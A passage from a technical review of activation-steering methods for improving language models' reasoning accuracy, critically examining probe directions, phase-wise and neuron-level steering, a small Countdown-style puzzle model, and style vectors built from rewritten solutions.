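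The paper tests a cruder intervention than trajectory steering, though it doesn't compare steering with a random vector. When the model was about to give its answer, a probe flagged runs that would probably fail, and the researchers inserted the word "Step" to make the model continue. The probe flagged about 162 runs, of which 90 were wrong. The extra step corrected 26 of these but made 14 right answers wrong, for a net gain of 12 problems, or 0.9 points. That is about two-thirds of the estimated gain from trajectory steering, even though the word "Step" carries no information about how to solve the problem. Both the choice of runs and the wording mattered. Inserting "Step" into every run lowered accuracy by 1.6 points, and inserting "Wait, let me double check" into the flagged runs lowered it slightly.

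Trajectory steering may work in a similar way. The researchers computed the path at the last layer. If they also added the correction there, it could directly change only the next token. At a step boundary, that token begins either another step or the answer. The paper checks whether length explains its predictions of correctness, but not whether steered runs contain more steps.

### A separate direction for each phase

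He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories*, object to averaging by step number. The second step may set up the problem in one solution and contain the main calculation in another. They instead divide every run into the same number of phases $K$, which is the most common number of steps in the training runs. Step $j$ of a run with $L$ steps goes into phase

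$$b = 1 + \text{round}\left(\frac{(j-1)(K-1)}{L-1}\right)$$

With five phases, the steps of a three-step run fall into phases 1, 3 and 5, and the steps of a seven-step run fall into phases 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4 and 5.

He and colleagues sampled 32 runs per question and compared right and wrong runs only within the same question and phase, which controls for question difficulty. They also used these runs to test how much ordinary correctness probes depend on difficulty. With Llama-3.1-8B, a probe applied 15% of the way through the solution had an AUROC of 0.72 across GSM8K questions, but only 0.56 when it compared runs on the same question. On MATH, the score fell from 0.65 to 0.49. Averages over four models fell to between 0.51 and 0.55 on all three benchmarks, although the R1-trained Llama's score barely changed on GSM8K (0.63 to 0.62). These early probes therefore mostly detect properties of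 the question. Later activations carry more information about the run itself, and a scorer trained on the last phase reached 0.76 on GSM8K and 0.77 on MATH when comparing runs on the same question.

To learn a direction for each phase, they fitted a linear score $s_b$ that should be higher for the right run in each pair:

$$\mathcal{L}_b = -\sum_{\text{pairs}} \log \sigma\big(s_b(h^+) - s_b(h^-)\big)$$

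Here $\sigma$ turns a difference in scores into a probability. The loss is 0.13 if the right run scores two points higher and 2.13 if it scores two points lower. A further term, omitted here, discourages large weights.

During generation, they add the phase's direction with a strength that depends on how far the current score is below a reference level $\tau_b$:

$$\lambda = \min\big\{\lambda_{\max},\; \alpha \max(0,\; \tau_b - s_b(h))\big\}$$

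On GSM8K, both $\alpha$ and $\lambda_{\max}$ were 5. A state that scores 0.4 below the reference gets a push of 2, and one that scores 1 or more below gets the maximum of 5. The trigger doesn't require the right answer, but it isn't very selective. About a quarter of the states in successful training runs would also have received a push, because the reference is the lower quartile of their scores. Training compares scores only within a question, but the reference is the same for all questions, so the trigger may fire on nearly every run for some questions and rarely for others.

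On GSM8K, steering repaired 38.7% of wrong runs and spoiled 3.3% of right ones. The unsteered model was right 79.3% of the time, so the expected change is

$$20.7\% \times 0.387 - 79.3\% \times 0.033 \approx 8.0\% - 2.6\% = 5.4\%$$

This matches the reported rise to 84.6%, apart from rounding. The percentages fit a test on 150 problems, with 12 wrong answers corrected and four correct answers made wrong. The paper describes a GSM8K test set of 500 problems, but no whole number of correct answers out of 500 gives 79.3%. The table converts all the reported rates into numbers of problems. BBH here means a set of short logic puzzles about the order of three objects.

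| Phase steered | GSM8K (150): repaired / spoiled | MATH (150): repaired / spoiled | BBH (75): repaired / spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 10 / 4 | 11 / 3 | 11 / 10 |
| Second only | 8 / 3 | 6 / 2 | 1 / 4 |
| Third only | 1 / 0 | 2 / 2 | 7 / 11 |
| Fourth only | 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 2 / 1 |
| Fifth only | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 2 |
| All phases | 12 / 4 | 11 / 3 | 11 / 10 |

If repairs and losses were equally likely, a split as uneven as 12 to 4 would occur about 8% of the time, and one as uneven as 11 to 3 about 6% of the time. The three benchmarks together have 34 repairs and 17 losses, and a split that uneven would occur about 2% of the time. So steering probably helped, but the size of the gain is uncertain. On the logic puzzles, the results look like those of a second attempt without steering. Steering repaired more than half of the wrong answers there, but it also made almost as many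 right answers wrong.

An appendix indicates how often failures are repaired by chance. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, a single unsteered Llama run answered 68.2% of questions correctly, but at least one of four runs was correct on 85.0%. More than half of the questions missed on the first run were therefore answered correctly in at least one of the next three. Guessing helps on a multiple-choice test, so the figure would be lower for word problems. Even so, a repair rate of 38.7% isn't remarkable by itself. Better evidence that steering helps is that it made only four correct answers wrong on GSM8K.

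He and colleagues report that early phases respond more to steering, and suggest that an early intervention affects more of the remaining solution. They steer at the last layer, so steering works only by changing the words the model writes, and a different word in the first step may lead to a different plan. By the last phase, the text already contains most of the working, so steering can have the least effect there even if that is where correctness is easiest to detect.

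But repairs that happened by chance would follow the same pattern, because a new attempt can only avoid mistakes from the step where it starts onward. The paper doesn't test a random direction of the same length in the first phase, which would help to distinguish the two explanations. The pattern also doesn't hold on the logic puzzles, where steering the third phase changed 18 outcomes and steering the second changed five.

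There is little evidence that the later directions are needed. Steering all phases gave the same results as steering only the first on MATH and BBH, and fixed two more problems than steering only the first on GSM8K. In Nwadike and colleagues' small arithmetic model, repeated steering mostly added failures.

The steered solutions were about 4% longer on GSM8K and MATH and 14% longer on BBH. These increases are small, but He and colleagues didn't test whether the extra text accounts for any of the gain. They also counted an answer as wrong if their program couldn't extract it, so steering could have corrected some answers only by changing their format.

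### Steering towards steps that look better

Kazama, Shirafuji and Saito (2026), in *GeoSteer*, tried to improve the intermediate steps directly. GPT-OSS-20B wrote a good and a flawed solution to each GSM8K training problem and scored every partial solution between 0 and 1. The researchers trained a small network to predict this score from the steered model's activations. During generation, they moved each activation in the direction $g$ that raises the predicted score fastest:

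$$h' = h + \beta\,\frac{g}{\lVert g \rVert}$$

This direction depends on the current activation, so it can change from step to step. The paper reports an average gain of 0.9 points over four Qwen3 models, but no single steering strength in its results gives that average. At a strength of 10, the average gain was 0.1 points. At 150, the 1.7-billion-parameter model gained a statistically significant 2.6 points, while the smallest model lost 9.1 points.

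The predicted quality scores of right and wrong runs largely overlapped from beginning to end. Kazama and colleagues conclude that the score reflects whether each step is locally coherent and is a poor guide to whether the whole solution is correct. A run can score well throughout and still get the last sum wrong. GPT-4o, which they also had compare steered and unsteered solutions, usually preferred the steered ones at moderate strengths. However, they told it to treat a correct final answer as the most important criterion, so its preferences don't measure the quality of the reasoning separately from accuracy.

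### Changing fifty neurons

*Identifying and Transferring Reasoning-Critical Neurons* steers individual neurons, which are the intermediate numbers that a layer's feed-forward network computes. The researchers collected right and wrong runs on the same problems, usually four pairs for each of 15 problems. They averaged each neuron's activation over each run, then compared the averages within each pair.

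They kept only neurons whose averages for right and wrong runs had opposite signs, then chose the 50 with the largest differences between the two averages. A neuron that averages 0.2 on right runs and −0.1 on wrong ones qualifies, but one that averages 3 and 1 does not, although its difference is larger. The sign requirement had only a small effect, since without it the model solved one fewer problem on AIME 2024 and two fewer on AIME 2025.

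Before the model writes anything, a separate classifier uses the activations on the question to predict whether the unsteered model will fail. If it predicts failure, the method steers the 50 neurons at every token of the solution. The classifier's AUROC on AIME was 0.83. The researchers trained it on other problems with known outcomes, so it doesn't use the answer to the test problem. Like any probe that uses only the question, it can't detect when a particular run starts to go wrong.

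Steering raised Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy from 47.8% to 60.9% on AIME 2024 and from 40.9% to 54.5% on AIME 2025. The test sets contained 23 and 22 problems, so each gain is three problems. On another 150 AIME problems, the model solved 79 instead of 71, and on the 1,319 problems of GSM8K it solved 1,175 instead of 1,165. Scores rose on all ten benchmarks. Four of these test programming, but two of the four reuse the other two's problems with stricter checks. The researchers searched for the best steering strength but don't mention using separate problems for that search, so the gains may be somewhat inflated.

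Neurons chosen using AIME also worked on the seven non-AIME benchmarks, at least as well as neurons chosen for each benchmark separately. They also helped with programming. The paper suggests they are part of a general reasoning mechanism. They could also control a general working habit, such as whether the model keeps checking or repeats itself.

In one of the paper's three examples of repaired runs, the problem is to find the greatest number that is always less than $BD^2$, the squared diagonal of a rhombus whose corners lie on a hyperbola. The unsteered run derives the right formula but lets one variable approach zero, which gives 80. The steered run rules this out using the hyperbola and reaches the correct answer, 480. The steered run's mathematics is better, but a successful second attempt without steering could look the same.

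This study has better controls than the others. Steering random neurons lowered the number of problems solved by three on each test, to eight on AIME 2024 and six on AIME 2025. This is evidence that the choice of neurons matters, though the counts are small. Solution length doesn't seem to explain the gains either. Steered solutions had 8% fewer words on AMC-12, a high-school competition, and 12% more on HumanEval, a programming test, with little change on most other benchmarks.

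The researchers also compared steering with majority voting, which samples four solutions and takes the most common answer. Majority voting solved 11 problems on each AIME set, while a single steered run solved 14 and 12. Majority voting differs from a fresh attempt, though, because if a model usually makes the same mistake, that mistake will be the most common answer.

A more direct comparison, on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 reasoning model, weakens the case for steering. The main experiments use greedy decoding, but the researchers also ran this model four times with the sampling settings that Qwen's developers recommend. The table shows the number of problems solved, with the sampled results averaged over the four runs.

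| Problem set | Greedy, unsteered | Greedy, steered | Sampled, unsteered | Sampled, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (23 problems) | 13 | 15 | 14 | 14.25 |
| AIME 2025 (22 problems) | 14 | 17 | 16.5 | 16.75 |

On the two problem sets, steering gained two and three problems under greedy decoding, but only a quarter of a problem each under sampling. Switching the unsteered model from greedy decoding to sampling gained one and 2.5 problems. Most of the apparent improvement in this model could therefore come from avoiding a weakness of greedy decoding. This may not hold for the smaller model, where intervening on random neurons worsened results, and the paper does not test steering with repeated sampling on AIME for that model.

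A small change to the prompt also moved the smaller model's scores by about as much as steering did. Removing the phrase "Let's think step by step" lowered the unsteered model's score from 11 problems to 7 on AIME 2024 and raised it from 9 to 11 on AIME 2025. With the phrase removed, steering gained three problems on AIME 2024 and none on AIME 2025.

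## A controlled experiment in which every step can be checked

Benchmark trials grade a run by its final answer, so a rise in accuracy doesn't show whether the steps got better. Nwadike and colleagues avoided this problem by training their small model on a number puzzle in which a program can check every step.

### The ChainSearch puzzle

ChainSearch adapts the numbers round of the television game show Countdown. The player gets six numbers and a target between 100 and 999. On each move, the player adds, subtracts, multiplies or divides two numbers and replaces them with the result. The player can use each number only once and doesn't have to use them all, and every result must be a positive whole number.

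In the paper's example, the numbers are 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75, and the target is 425. The solution starts with 6 × 75 = 450, which leaves 3, 10, 10, 50 and 450. The next step is BACK, a marker that restores the original six numbers. Nwadike and colleagues added BACK to the game so that abandoned attempts appear in the text. The solution then multiplies 10 by 50 to get 500, subtracts 75 to reach 425, and ends with the word SUCCESS and the expression (10 × 50) − 75.

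They give every step two labels. Reachability records whether further moves from the current numbers can still produce the target without going back. Final-answer correctness records whether the expression at the end of the run equals the target, so it is the same for every step in a run. A run can reach a dead end, go back and still succeed.

The paper presents the move to 450 as a dead end, but this is a mistake, because the remaining numbers still lead to the target:

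$$10 \div 10 = 1, \qquad 3 - 1 = 2, \qquad 50 \div 2 = 25, \qquad 450 - 25 = 425$$

A real dead end would come later, if the model turned 3, 10, 10 and 50 into 12, because no operation on the remaining 12 and 450 gives 425. The mistake doesn't affect the results if it is only in the illustration. But if the labelling program also missed such solutions, some states in the "unreachable" group were still solvable, which would blur the reachability directions. The final-answer labels are unaffected either way, since a program only has to evaluate an expression to assign them.

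### A model with almost no formatting errors

The model has four layers and three million parameters, less than a two-thousandth of the size of Llama-3.1-8B. Nwadike and colleagues trained it from scratch in two stages. It first learned from nearly seven million random runs, which contained legal moves and backtracking but didn't have to reach the target. It then learned from about 808,000 solutions written by a search program. At each point, the program scored a possible continuation $n$ by

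$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n)$$

where $g$ counts the moves already made and $h$ estimates how far away the target is. The estimate uses tactics of human players, such as getting close with one large multiplication and then closing the gap. The model never received a reward for solving a puzzle. It only learned to predict the next token of these texts.

The model solved 25.20% of the puzzles after the first stage and 71.12% of 9,000 test puzzles after the second. A program could parse 99.33% of its final expressions, which leaves about 60 unreadable answers, compared with nearly 2,600 wrong ones. If a vector made all 60 readable and correct, accuracy would rise by only 0.67 points, or fewer than two puzzles in a test of 256. This almost rules out answer format as an explanation for any gain. The rigid layout also prevents most changes of style, although runs can still vary in length and in how often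 they backtrack.

Keeping all puzzles with the same target on one side of the split guards against near-copies appearing on both sides. For example, the numbers 1, 2, 6, 8, 25, 50 and the numbers 2, 3, 6, 8, 25, 50 both give 202 as 2 + (8 × 25). Because the researchers trained the model from scratch, they also know all of its training data and can rule out the contamination they suspected in earlier probes of public models.

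The model then attempted another 115,367 puzzles that were not in its training data. About 83,000 of these runs were used to build the directions, 16,000 to choose settings and 16,000 for the final test. The same model produced both the successful and the failed runs, so the two groups don't differ in authorship.

### What the directions have in common

The researchers computed probe weights and differences in means at 41 places in the model: every attention head, the residual stream and feed-forward output of each layer, and the final state. They repeated this for different kinds of token, including the two numbers in a move, the operator, the result, BACK and SUCCESS.

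Probes predicted final-answer correctness better than chance early in a run. Their AUROC dipped slightly, then climbed to about 0.94 by the end. Leaving out runs with more than eight BACK moves hardly changed the curve, so the rise doesn't come mainly from unusually long searches. The high score at the end is expected, because the text by then usually shows whether the run has reached the target. Early in a run, a probe may be detecting how hard the puzzle is. Both the probe analysis and the difference in means pool runs from all puzzles, so the difference in means has the weakness of pooled contrasts described earlier.

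Reachability is also confounded with how many numbers are left. Five numbers allow many more combinations than two, so the target is more often reachable when more numbers remain. A reachability direction may therefore partly encode the count of remaining numbers, and steering along it wouldn't change the actual count.

At attention heads, the difference-in-means directions for the two labels had a cosine similarity of about 0.5, so moving the state one unit along either direction also moves it about half a unit along the other. It makes sense that the directions agree only moderately, since a run can leave a dead end and still finish correctly.

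Nwadike and colleagues also tested whether the final-answer direction stays the same over the course of a run. For $K$ kinds of token, each with a direction $u_p$ of length 1, they calculated

$$S = \frac{K\,\lVert \bar{u} \rVert^2 - 1}{K - 1}, \qquad \bar{u} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{p=1}^{K} u_p$$

which equals the average cosine between pairs of different directions. It is 1 if they are all identical and 0 if they are all at right angles. Differences in means were the most consistent, especially at attention heads, so the researchers began their steering tests there.

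A direction can be consistent for reasons unrelated to good reasoning. For example, a direction that encoded a puzzle's difficulty could look stable from one token to the next, because difficulty doesn't change during a run. The directions from direct optimisation were much less consistent. In most of the model, they were about as similar to the other two kinds of direction as random vectors were.

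### What steering changed

To test a vector, the researchers had the model write new solutions to the same puzzles with and without the vector. The table shows results from attention heads, along with the probability of a split this uneven between repairs and losses if the two were equally likely. At its usual success rate, the model would get about 74 of the 256 puzzles wrong without steering.

| Vector | Repaired | Spoiled | Chance of a split at least this uneven |
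|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 5 | 4 | 100% |
| Direct optimisation | 5 | 3 | 73% |
| Probe weights, all 22 available heads | 3 | 7 | 34% |

These tests varied the type of vector and the number of heads, and the most repairs any of them produced was five. Choosing the heads where right and wrong runs differed most worked no better than choosing heads at random. Steering other parts of the model also had small, mixed effects, and several of the largest effects were harmful.

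Reversing the difference-in-means vectors is perhaps the more informative test. If a vector moved the model from wrong reasoning towards right reasoning, the opposite vector should make it perform worse, as happened when Dutta and colleagues reversed theirs on GSM8K. In ChainSearch, neither the original vectors nor the reversed ones were consistently better.

The exact labels also let the researchers check whether the target was still reachable from the first state after the intervention, before later moves could hide an improvement. Steering rarely changed this, and when it did, it could help or hurt. There may have been few fatal mistakes to prevent at the start of a run, if most opening moves leave the puzzle solvable, as 6 × 75 does.

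In a test on 512 puzzles, adding a vector throughout the run changed more outcomes than adding it only before the first move, but most of the changes were from success to failure. Stronger vectors also tended to change more outcomes, turning some failures into successes and some successes into failures.

The vectors changed the length of runs, how often the model backtracked and whether its final expression was readable, but these effects depended on the type of vector and where the researchers added it. They showed no common pattern of better reasoning. More backtracking, for instance, would help a run in a dead end but waste moves in a run that was on course.

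A related experiment suggests what a correctness direction might control instead. In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, on puzzles with three or four numbers. After each attempt, the model writes either "this works" or "not" followed by the target number. A probe usually distinguished successful from unsuccessful attempts with more than 90% accuracy.

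When the researchers added the probe direction, the model declared success on wrong sums. With a target of 46, it calculated 87 − 38 + 3 = 52, wrote that it had found the answer and submitted that expression. They published only three such examples, and in one of them the model reversed its verdict and kept searching. Disabling parts of the model gave stronger evidence. On 300 puzzles that the model had originally solved, disabling three of its 576 attention heads almost always made it reject its correct solutions. So a direction can affect whether the model accepts an answer without helping it find one.

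### Direct optimisation as a control

A difference in means might fail only because averaging picks the wrong direction. Direct optimisation can find useful directions along which the successful and failed runs don't differ, so when it also fails, averaging is less likely to be the cause of the poor results.

The optimisation in ChainSearch works on runs that the model has already written. Suppose a run on the 425 puzzle ends in (6 × 75) − 10, which equals 440. The researchers keep the whole run up to that expression and adjust the vector so that a correct expression, such as (10 × 50) − 75, becomes more probable in its place. Because the earlier text is fixed, the optimisation can't reward the vector for making the model try 10 × 50 earlier. If the run was successful, the correct expression is the one the model wrote, so these examples mostly reward the vector for making the model copy out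 a solution it has already found.

The loss can also fall without changing many answers. Suppose the right expression has a probability of 1% after a failed run and 90% after a successful one, and treat each expression as a single token. If the vector raises these probabilities to 10% and 99%, the loss on the two runs falls by

$$\ln\frac{0.10}{0.01} \approx 2.30 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \ln\frac{0.99}{0.90} \approx 0.10$$

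Nearly all the improvement comes from the failed run, where the model would still give a wrong answer 90% of the time.

When the model writes freely, adding the vector before the first move can change which two numbers the model combines, and every later step follows from that choice. The vector was not optimised for good opening moves.

The researchers ruled out one technical explanation. They had scaled every vector to length 1 before choosing a strength, which discards the length found by optimisation. When they restored the original length, the vectors changed more outcomes but, in the settings tested, spoiled more answers than they corrected.

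### Whether optimisation should find every useful habit

Other researchers have raised accuracy in larger models by steering habits, for example by reducing excessive reflection. Nwadike and colleagues argue that if steering improves correctness through a change in behaviour, then a vector optimised directly for correctness should, in theory, recover both the improvement and the behaviour behind it. Write $A(v)$ for the accuracy of new runs with vector $v$ added. If $v^*$ is the best possible vector, then it must do at least as well as one that changes a useful habit:

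$$A(v^*) = \max_v A(v) \;\geq\; A(v_{\text{habit}})$$

This is true, but they maximised the probability of a right answer after fixed text, not $A$. A vector whose only effect was to make the model leave dead ends sooner would improve new runs, but it wouldn't help on a run whose BACK moves were already written, so the optimisation would not favour it. The argument also assumes that both vectors are added at the same tokens. A search for a vector added at one kind of token can't find a habit vector that is added at every token.

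A fairer test would train the vector according to the outcomes of runs that the model writes with the vector in place. Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) did this with larger models in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*. They kept the model's weights fixed and added an adjustable vector after every layer. The model wrote several solutions to each problem, and reinforcement learning adjusted the vectors to favour solutions with the right answer in a box.

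For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the vectors raised accuracy on GSM8K from 66.0% to 87.2%, the same score as training all the weights. On MATH, accuracy rose from 32.5% to 50.8%, compared with 52.4% for full training. Optimising for correct answers in new runs can therefore produce vectors that greatly improve accuracy. Sinii and colleagues conclude that the model already had the necessary reasoning skills and that the vectors amplified them.

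Much of the gain probably came from getting the model to format its answers correctly and show its working. Before training, two of the four models scored about 1% or less on GSM8K. The grader accepts only boxed answers, so wrong formatting is a more likely cause than poor arithmetic. The instruction-tuned Llama started much higher, but its final scores are close to what Llama-3.1-8B achieves elsewhere without any vector. Dutta and colleagues got 83.4% on GSM8K with a step-by-step prompt, and the unsteered model solved 48.6% of the MATH problems in RealControlBench. The final scores are about four points higher on GSM8K and two on MATH, and prompting alone may not explain that difference. The comparison is rough because the prompts, graders and samples of problems differ.

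Vectors trained only on GSM8K raised the same model's score on MATH to 48.5%, nearly as high as vectors trained on MATH itself. This transfer also suggests that the vectors encourage a habit of writing out steps and boxing the answer, though a general improvement in reasoning would carry over too.

These results support Nwadike and colleagues' argument in a limited form. A vector optimised for the outcome of new runs seems to recover useful behaviour, including behaviour as simple as using the right format. Nwadike and colleagues' model has almost no formatting errors to fix, and their optimisation didn't use new runs. Training a vector on ChainSearch with Sinii and colleagues' method would show which of these two differences matters more, and it should take little compute because the model is so small.

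### How far the negative result reaches

The steering tests are too small to exclude modest gains. If a vector repairs $b$ of $n$ puzzles and spoils $c$, an approximate 95% interval for the change in accuracy is

$$\frac{b-c}{n} \;\pm\; \frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{\,b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}\,}$$

For the directly optimised vector, with five repairs and three losses, this gives a range from −1.4 to +2.9 points. This result is compatible with a gain of one or two points, but hard to reconcile with a gain of five or more, like those reported for well-timed interventions on larger models.

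Nwadike and colleagues planned to use all 16,114 test puzzles only for vectors that looked promising on the first 256 or 512. This saves computation but can discard a useful vector. Suppose a vector repairs 3% of puzzles and spoils 1%. On 256 puzzles it would repair about eight and spoil about three, and a split at least that uneven arises by chance 23% of the time. On the full test set, the uncertainty in its net effect would shrink to about 0.3 percentage points either way, if outcomes changed as often as they did for the optimised vector. The choice of strength was also imprecise, because the paper compared strengths on only 16 validation puzzles each, and one puzzle changed the score by about six percentage points.

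The ChainSearch model may also have no better behaviour for a vector to bring out, because it learned to solve puzzles from one search program. A large language model has learned from many writers and can solve a problem in several ways, some more reliable than others. Some of the ChainSearch model's failures may also be copying errors instead of bad decisions, since about 5% of its moves leave a list of numbers that doesn't match the arithmetic. If these errors were independent, a run of seven moves would avoid them only 71% of the time. Not every error ruins a run, but it is hard to see how adding the same vector to every run would correct them.

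*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* reports a similar failure on medical questions with the much larger Llama-3.1-8B. None of 29 ways of adding fixed vectors reliably improved accuracy on the 1,273 questions. Steering from incorrect towards correct runs, along the direction shared by the vectors for different kinds of failure, lowered accuracy by 12.1 points. The model could clearly do better than it did in a single run, so lack of spare ability can't explain the failure. Taking the most common of ten sampled answers raised accuracy by 7.4 points to 72.7%, and at least one of the ten was right on 94.2% of questions, though lucky guesses inflate that figure. A programming error is also an unlikely explanation, because the same code did change how often the model refused requests when it used a refusal vector.

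In that study, a small neural network that calculated a different adjustment for each activation did somewhat better. It corrected 140 wrong answers and made 104 right answers wrong, a gain of 2.8 points (p = 0.025). This is weak evidence after so many other tests, but it fits Nwadike and colleagues' suggestion that a single straight direction may be too simple to capture correctness. Some probe directions do change a model's behaviour, and *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) begins with one of them.

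The choice of puzzle also limits the result. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* compared long runs that backtrack with several separate attempts at the same problem. Backtracking did worse on Countdown puzzles and better on Sudoku. A vector that improved a model's backtracking might therefore help little in ChainSearch and more in a task where revising earlier choices is useful.

The ChainSearch comparison also omits the paired contrast, which would remove puzzle difficulty from the vector by comparing right and wrong runs on the same puzzles. Researchers could collect such runs because the model is small enough to attempt each puzzle hundreds of times and a program can grade every attempt. They could even compare right and wrong moves from the same set of numbers.

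## Comparison with vectors built from differences of style

A program can check every step in ChainSearch, but not in ordinary mathematics. For ordinary mathematics, researchers can instead compare a correctness vector with one built from solutions that differ in style but are correct equally often. If the style vector raises accuracy just as much, the correctness vector's gain is not evidence that the vector points towards correctness.

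This is an argument about odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{correctness} \mid \text{gain})}{P(\text{style only} \mid \text{gain})} = \frac{P(\text{gain} \mid \text{correctness})}{P(\text{gain} \mid \text{style only})} \times \frac{P(\text{correctness})}{P(\text{style only})}$$

Suppose a true correctness direction would produce a two-point gain 60% of the time and a style vector only 10% of the time. Seeing the gain then multiplies the odds that the vector captures correctness rather than style by six. If style vectors produce such gains half the time, the factor falls to 1.2 and the gain provides almost no evidence either way.

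Two vectors can raise accuracy by the same amount in different ways, so equal gains don't prove that the correctness vector works through style. One could test whether it does by removing the style direction from the correctness vector and measuring whether the rest still raises accuracy.

### A vector for fewer, fuller steps

Ouyang, Lin and Kim (2026), in *DenseSteer*, built a style vector that comes close to this design. They had noticed that larger Qwen2.5 models, which are more accurate on GSM8K, often write fewer steps with more text in each. They measure this as reasoning density:

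$$\rho = \frac{N_{\text{tokens}}}{N_{\text{steps}}}$$

A new step starts at each blank line, so a solution of 280 tokens in seven paragraphs has a density of 40 tokens per step. Merging two of the paragraphs raises the density to about 47 without changing any words.

To build the vector, they had a small model solve 50 GSM8K problems and GPT-5.1 rewrite each solution into fewer, fuller steps with the same content. They fed both versions back to the small model, recorded the activation at the last token of each, and averaged the differences. During testing, they added this vector to one layer at every token.

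Ouyang and colleagues also checked whether the rewritten text was something the small model might have written itself. For a text of $T$ tokens, they calculated the average negative log-likelihood:

$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

A lower value means that the text is more predictable to the model. For example, two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 have an average negative log-probability of 0.40. For Qwen2.5-3B, solutions by a Llama model had the highest values, solutions by the larger Qwen2.5-7B had lower ones, and the rewrites had values close to those of the model's own solutions. Rewriting therefore avoids much of the difference in authorship that complicates RealControlBench, which adapted this method.

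The table gives accuracy in percent for the two 3-billion-parameter models in the main test.

| Method | Qwen2.5-3B: GSM8K | MATH-500 | Llama-3.2-3B: GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 83.6 | 63.0 | 79.0 | 46.0 |
| Rewriting instructions in the prompt | 20.0 | 32.8 | 31.3 | 19.6 |
| Vector from rewrites | 84.8 | 64.6 | 79.7 | 43.4 |
| Vector from a larger model's solutions | 85.3 | 59.8 | 80.9 | 44.4 |

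With the rewrite vector, Qwen solved about 16 more GSM8K problems and eight more MATH problems, while Llama solved about nine more GSM8K problems and 13 fewer MATH problems. Over all five benchmarks in the paper, Qwen's weighted average rose from 61.2% to 62.5% and Llama's from 52.5% to 52.7%. Qwen's gain of 16 on GSM8K is a net change, and it would be statistically significant at the 5% level only if no more than about 66 of the 1,319 answers switched between right and wrong. The effect is therefore small and uncertain, but it is about the size of the gains that Cai and colleagues found with vectors meant to capture correct reasoning.

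The larger model presumably solves more of the problems, so the vector built from its solutions should reflect a difference in correctness as well as in authorship. Both models scored higher on GSM8K with this vector than with the rewrite vector, but on MATH-500 it left Qwen 3.2 points below its unsteered score. If the difference in correctness was what helped on GSM8K, it is odd that the vector did not help Qwen on the harder problems in MATH-500.

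### What the rewrites changed

The comparison with style depends on whether GPT-5.1 corrected mistakes while rewriting. Ouyang and colleagues checked this with another language model and by hand. Every rewrite kept the original reasoning and final answer, and none fixed an error. The vector therefore contains essentially no contrast between right and wrong answers, so any gain it produces must come from something other than that contrast.

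Density probably doesn't explain the rewr

ite vector's gain either. The rewrites were very slightly less dense than the originals, averaging 38.40 tokens per step instead of 38.78. They also had fewer steps, 6.76 on average instead of 7.02, which made them about 5% shorter overall. A simple program that merged neighbouring steps and left the text otherwise almost unchanged raised the density to 41.14, but the vector built from its output gained less.

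The researchers built several more vectors from other kinds of rewriting and tested them with Qwen2.5-3B on GSM8K.

| Solutions contrasted with the model's own | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| No steering | 83.8 |
| GPT-5.1's own answers | 84.1 |
| Random merging of steps | 84.3 |
| Dense solutions with wrong reasoning or answers | 84.3 |
| Merging by a program | 84.4 |
| Random paraphrases | 84.6 |
| Rewrites by GPT-5-mini | 84.7 |
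| Rewrites by GPT-5.1 | 85.9 |

The vector from wrong solutions points from the model's own mostly correct work towards errors, so it should have lowered accuracy if a push along the correctness direction had a large effect. Instead, it raised accuracy by half a point. The vector from GPT-5.1's own answers, which are presumably almost all correct, gave a smaller gain than the vector from random paraphrases, though the difference is only about seven problems if the test covered all of GSM8K.

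Ouyang and colleagues emphasise the last row. They argue that the dense solution must also contain correct reasoning, since correct rewrites beat the wrong solutions by 1.6 points. This is some evidence that content matters. But the same method scored 84.8% in the main test and 85.9% here, although both used greedy decoding, so some setting must have differed. This 1.1-point difference is nearly as large as the lead over GPT-5-mini's rewrites. The table also includes no random vector for comparison, so the smaller gains might come from any mild disturbance at a well-chosen strength.

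A test on LogiQA, a set of logic questions, makes the name "dense reasoning" harder to defend. Steering raised exact-match accuracy from 44.2% to 58.2%, which Ouyang and colleagues interpret as a transfer of dense reasoning to logic. But the best strength was −4, which pushes the model away from the rewritten style. The gain could also come from a change in answer format, since answers were graded by exact match.

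### Why the prompt did so badly

When Ouyang and colleagues gave Qwen the rewriting instructions as a prompt, its GSM8K score fell from 83.6% to 20.0%. They found that the model often gave a final answer with no working, and concluded that small models have trouble following complex instructions about how to reason.

That may be part of the explanation, but it doesn't fit all the scores. The smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 42.4% on GSM8K with the prompt, more than twice the 3-billion-parameter model's score. The 3-billion-parameter model also did better on MATH-500 than on GSM8K, although MATH-500 is much harder. Perhaps this particular wording makes it skip its working, especially on problems that look easy.

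In that case, the prompt baseline involves no working at all, which makes it very easy for steering to beat. A fairer baseline would be a short prompt asking for fewer, fuller steps, tuned on development problems, as the vector was.

### Less reflection and fewer changes of approach

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, built a vector from passages that serve different functions in a reasoning run. They split each run at blank lines and sorted the passages by keywords. A passage that starts with "Wait" counts as reflection, one that starts with "Alternatively" as a change of approach, and one without any of the keywords as execution. They subtracted the average activation for reflection and changes of approach from the average for execution, then added the result at the end of each passage.

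This contrast doesn't depend on whether a run was correct, but the researchers chose it because failed runs contained more reflection and more changes of approach than successful runs at the same difficulty. That correlation doesn't show that these behaviors cause failure, since a model that has made a mistake has more reason to stop and check.

On MATH-500, SEAL raised the accuracy of the 1.5-billion-parameter R1-distilled Qwen model from 67.0% to 78.0% and cut the number of tokens by 30%. Most of this gain in accuracy doesn't require a vector, since making words such as "wait" and "alternatively" less probable raised accuracy to 76.6%. The gain was also much smaller with sampling than with greedy decoding. At a temperature of 0.6, the unsteered model scored 79.9%, higher than SEAL's score with greedy decoding, and SEAL raised this to only 81.6%.

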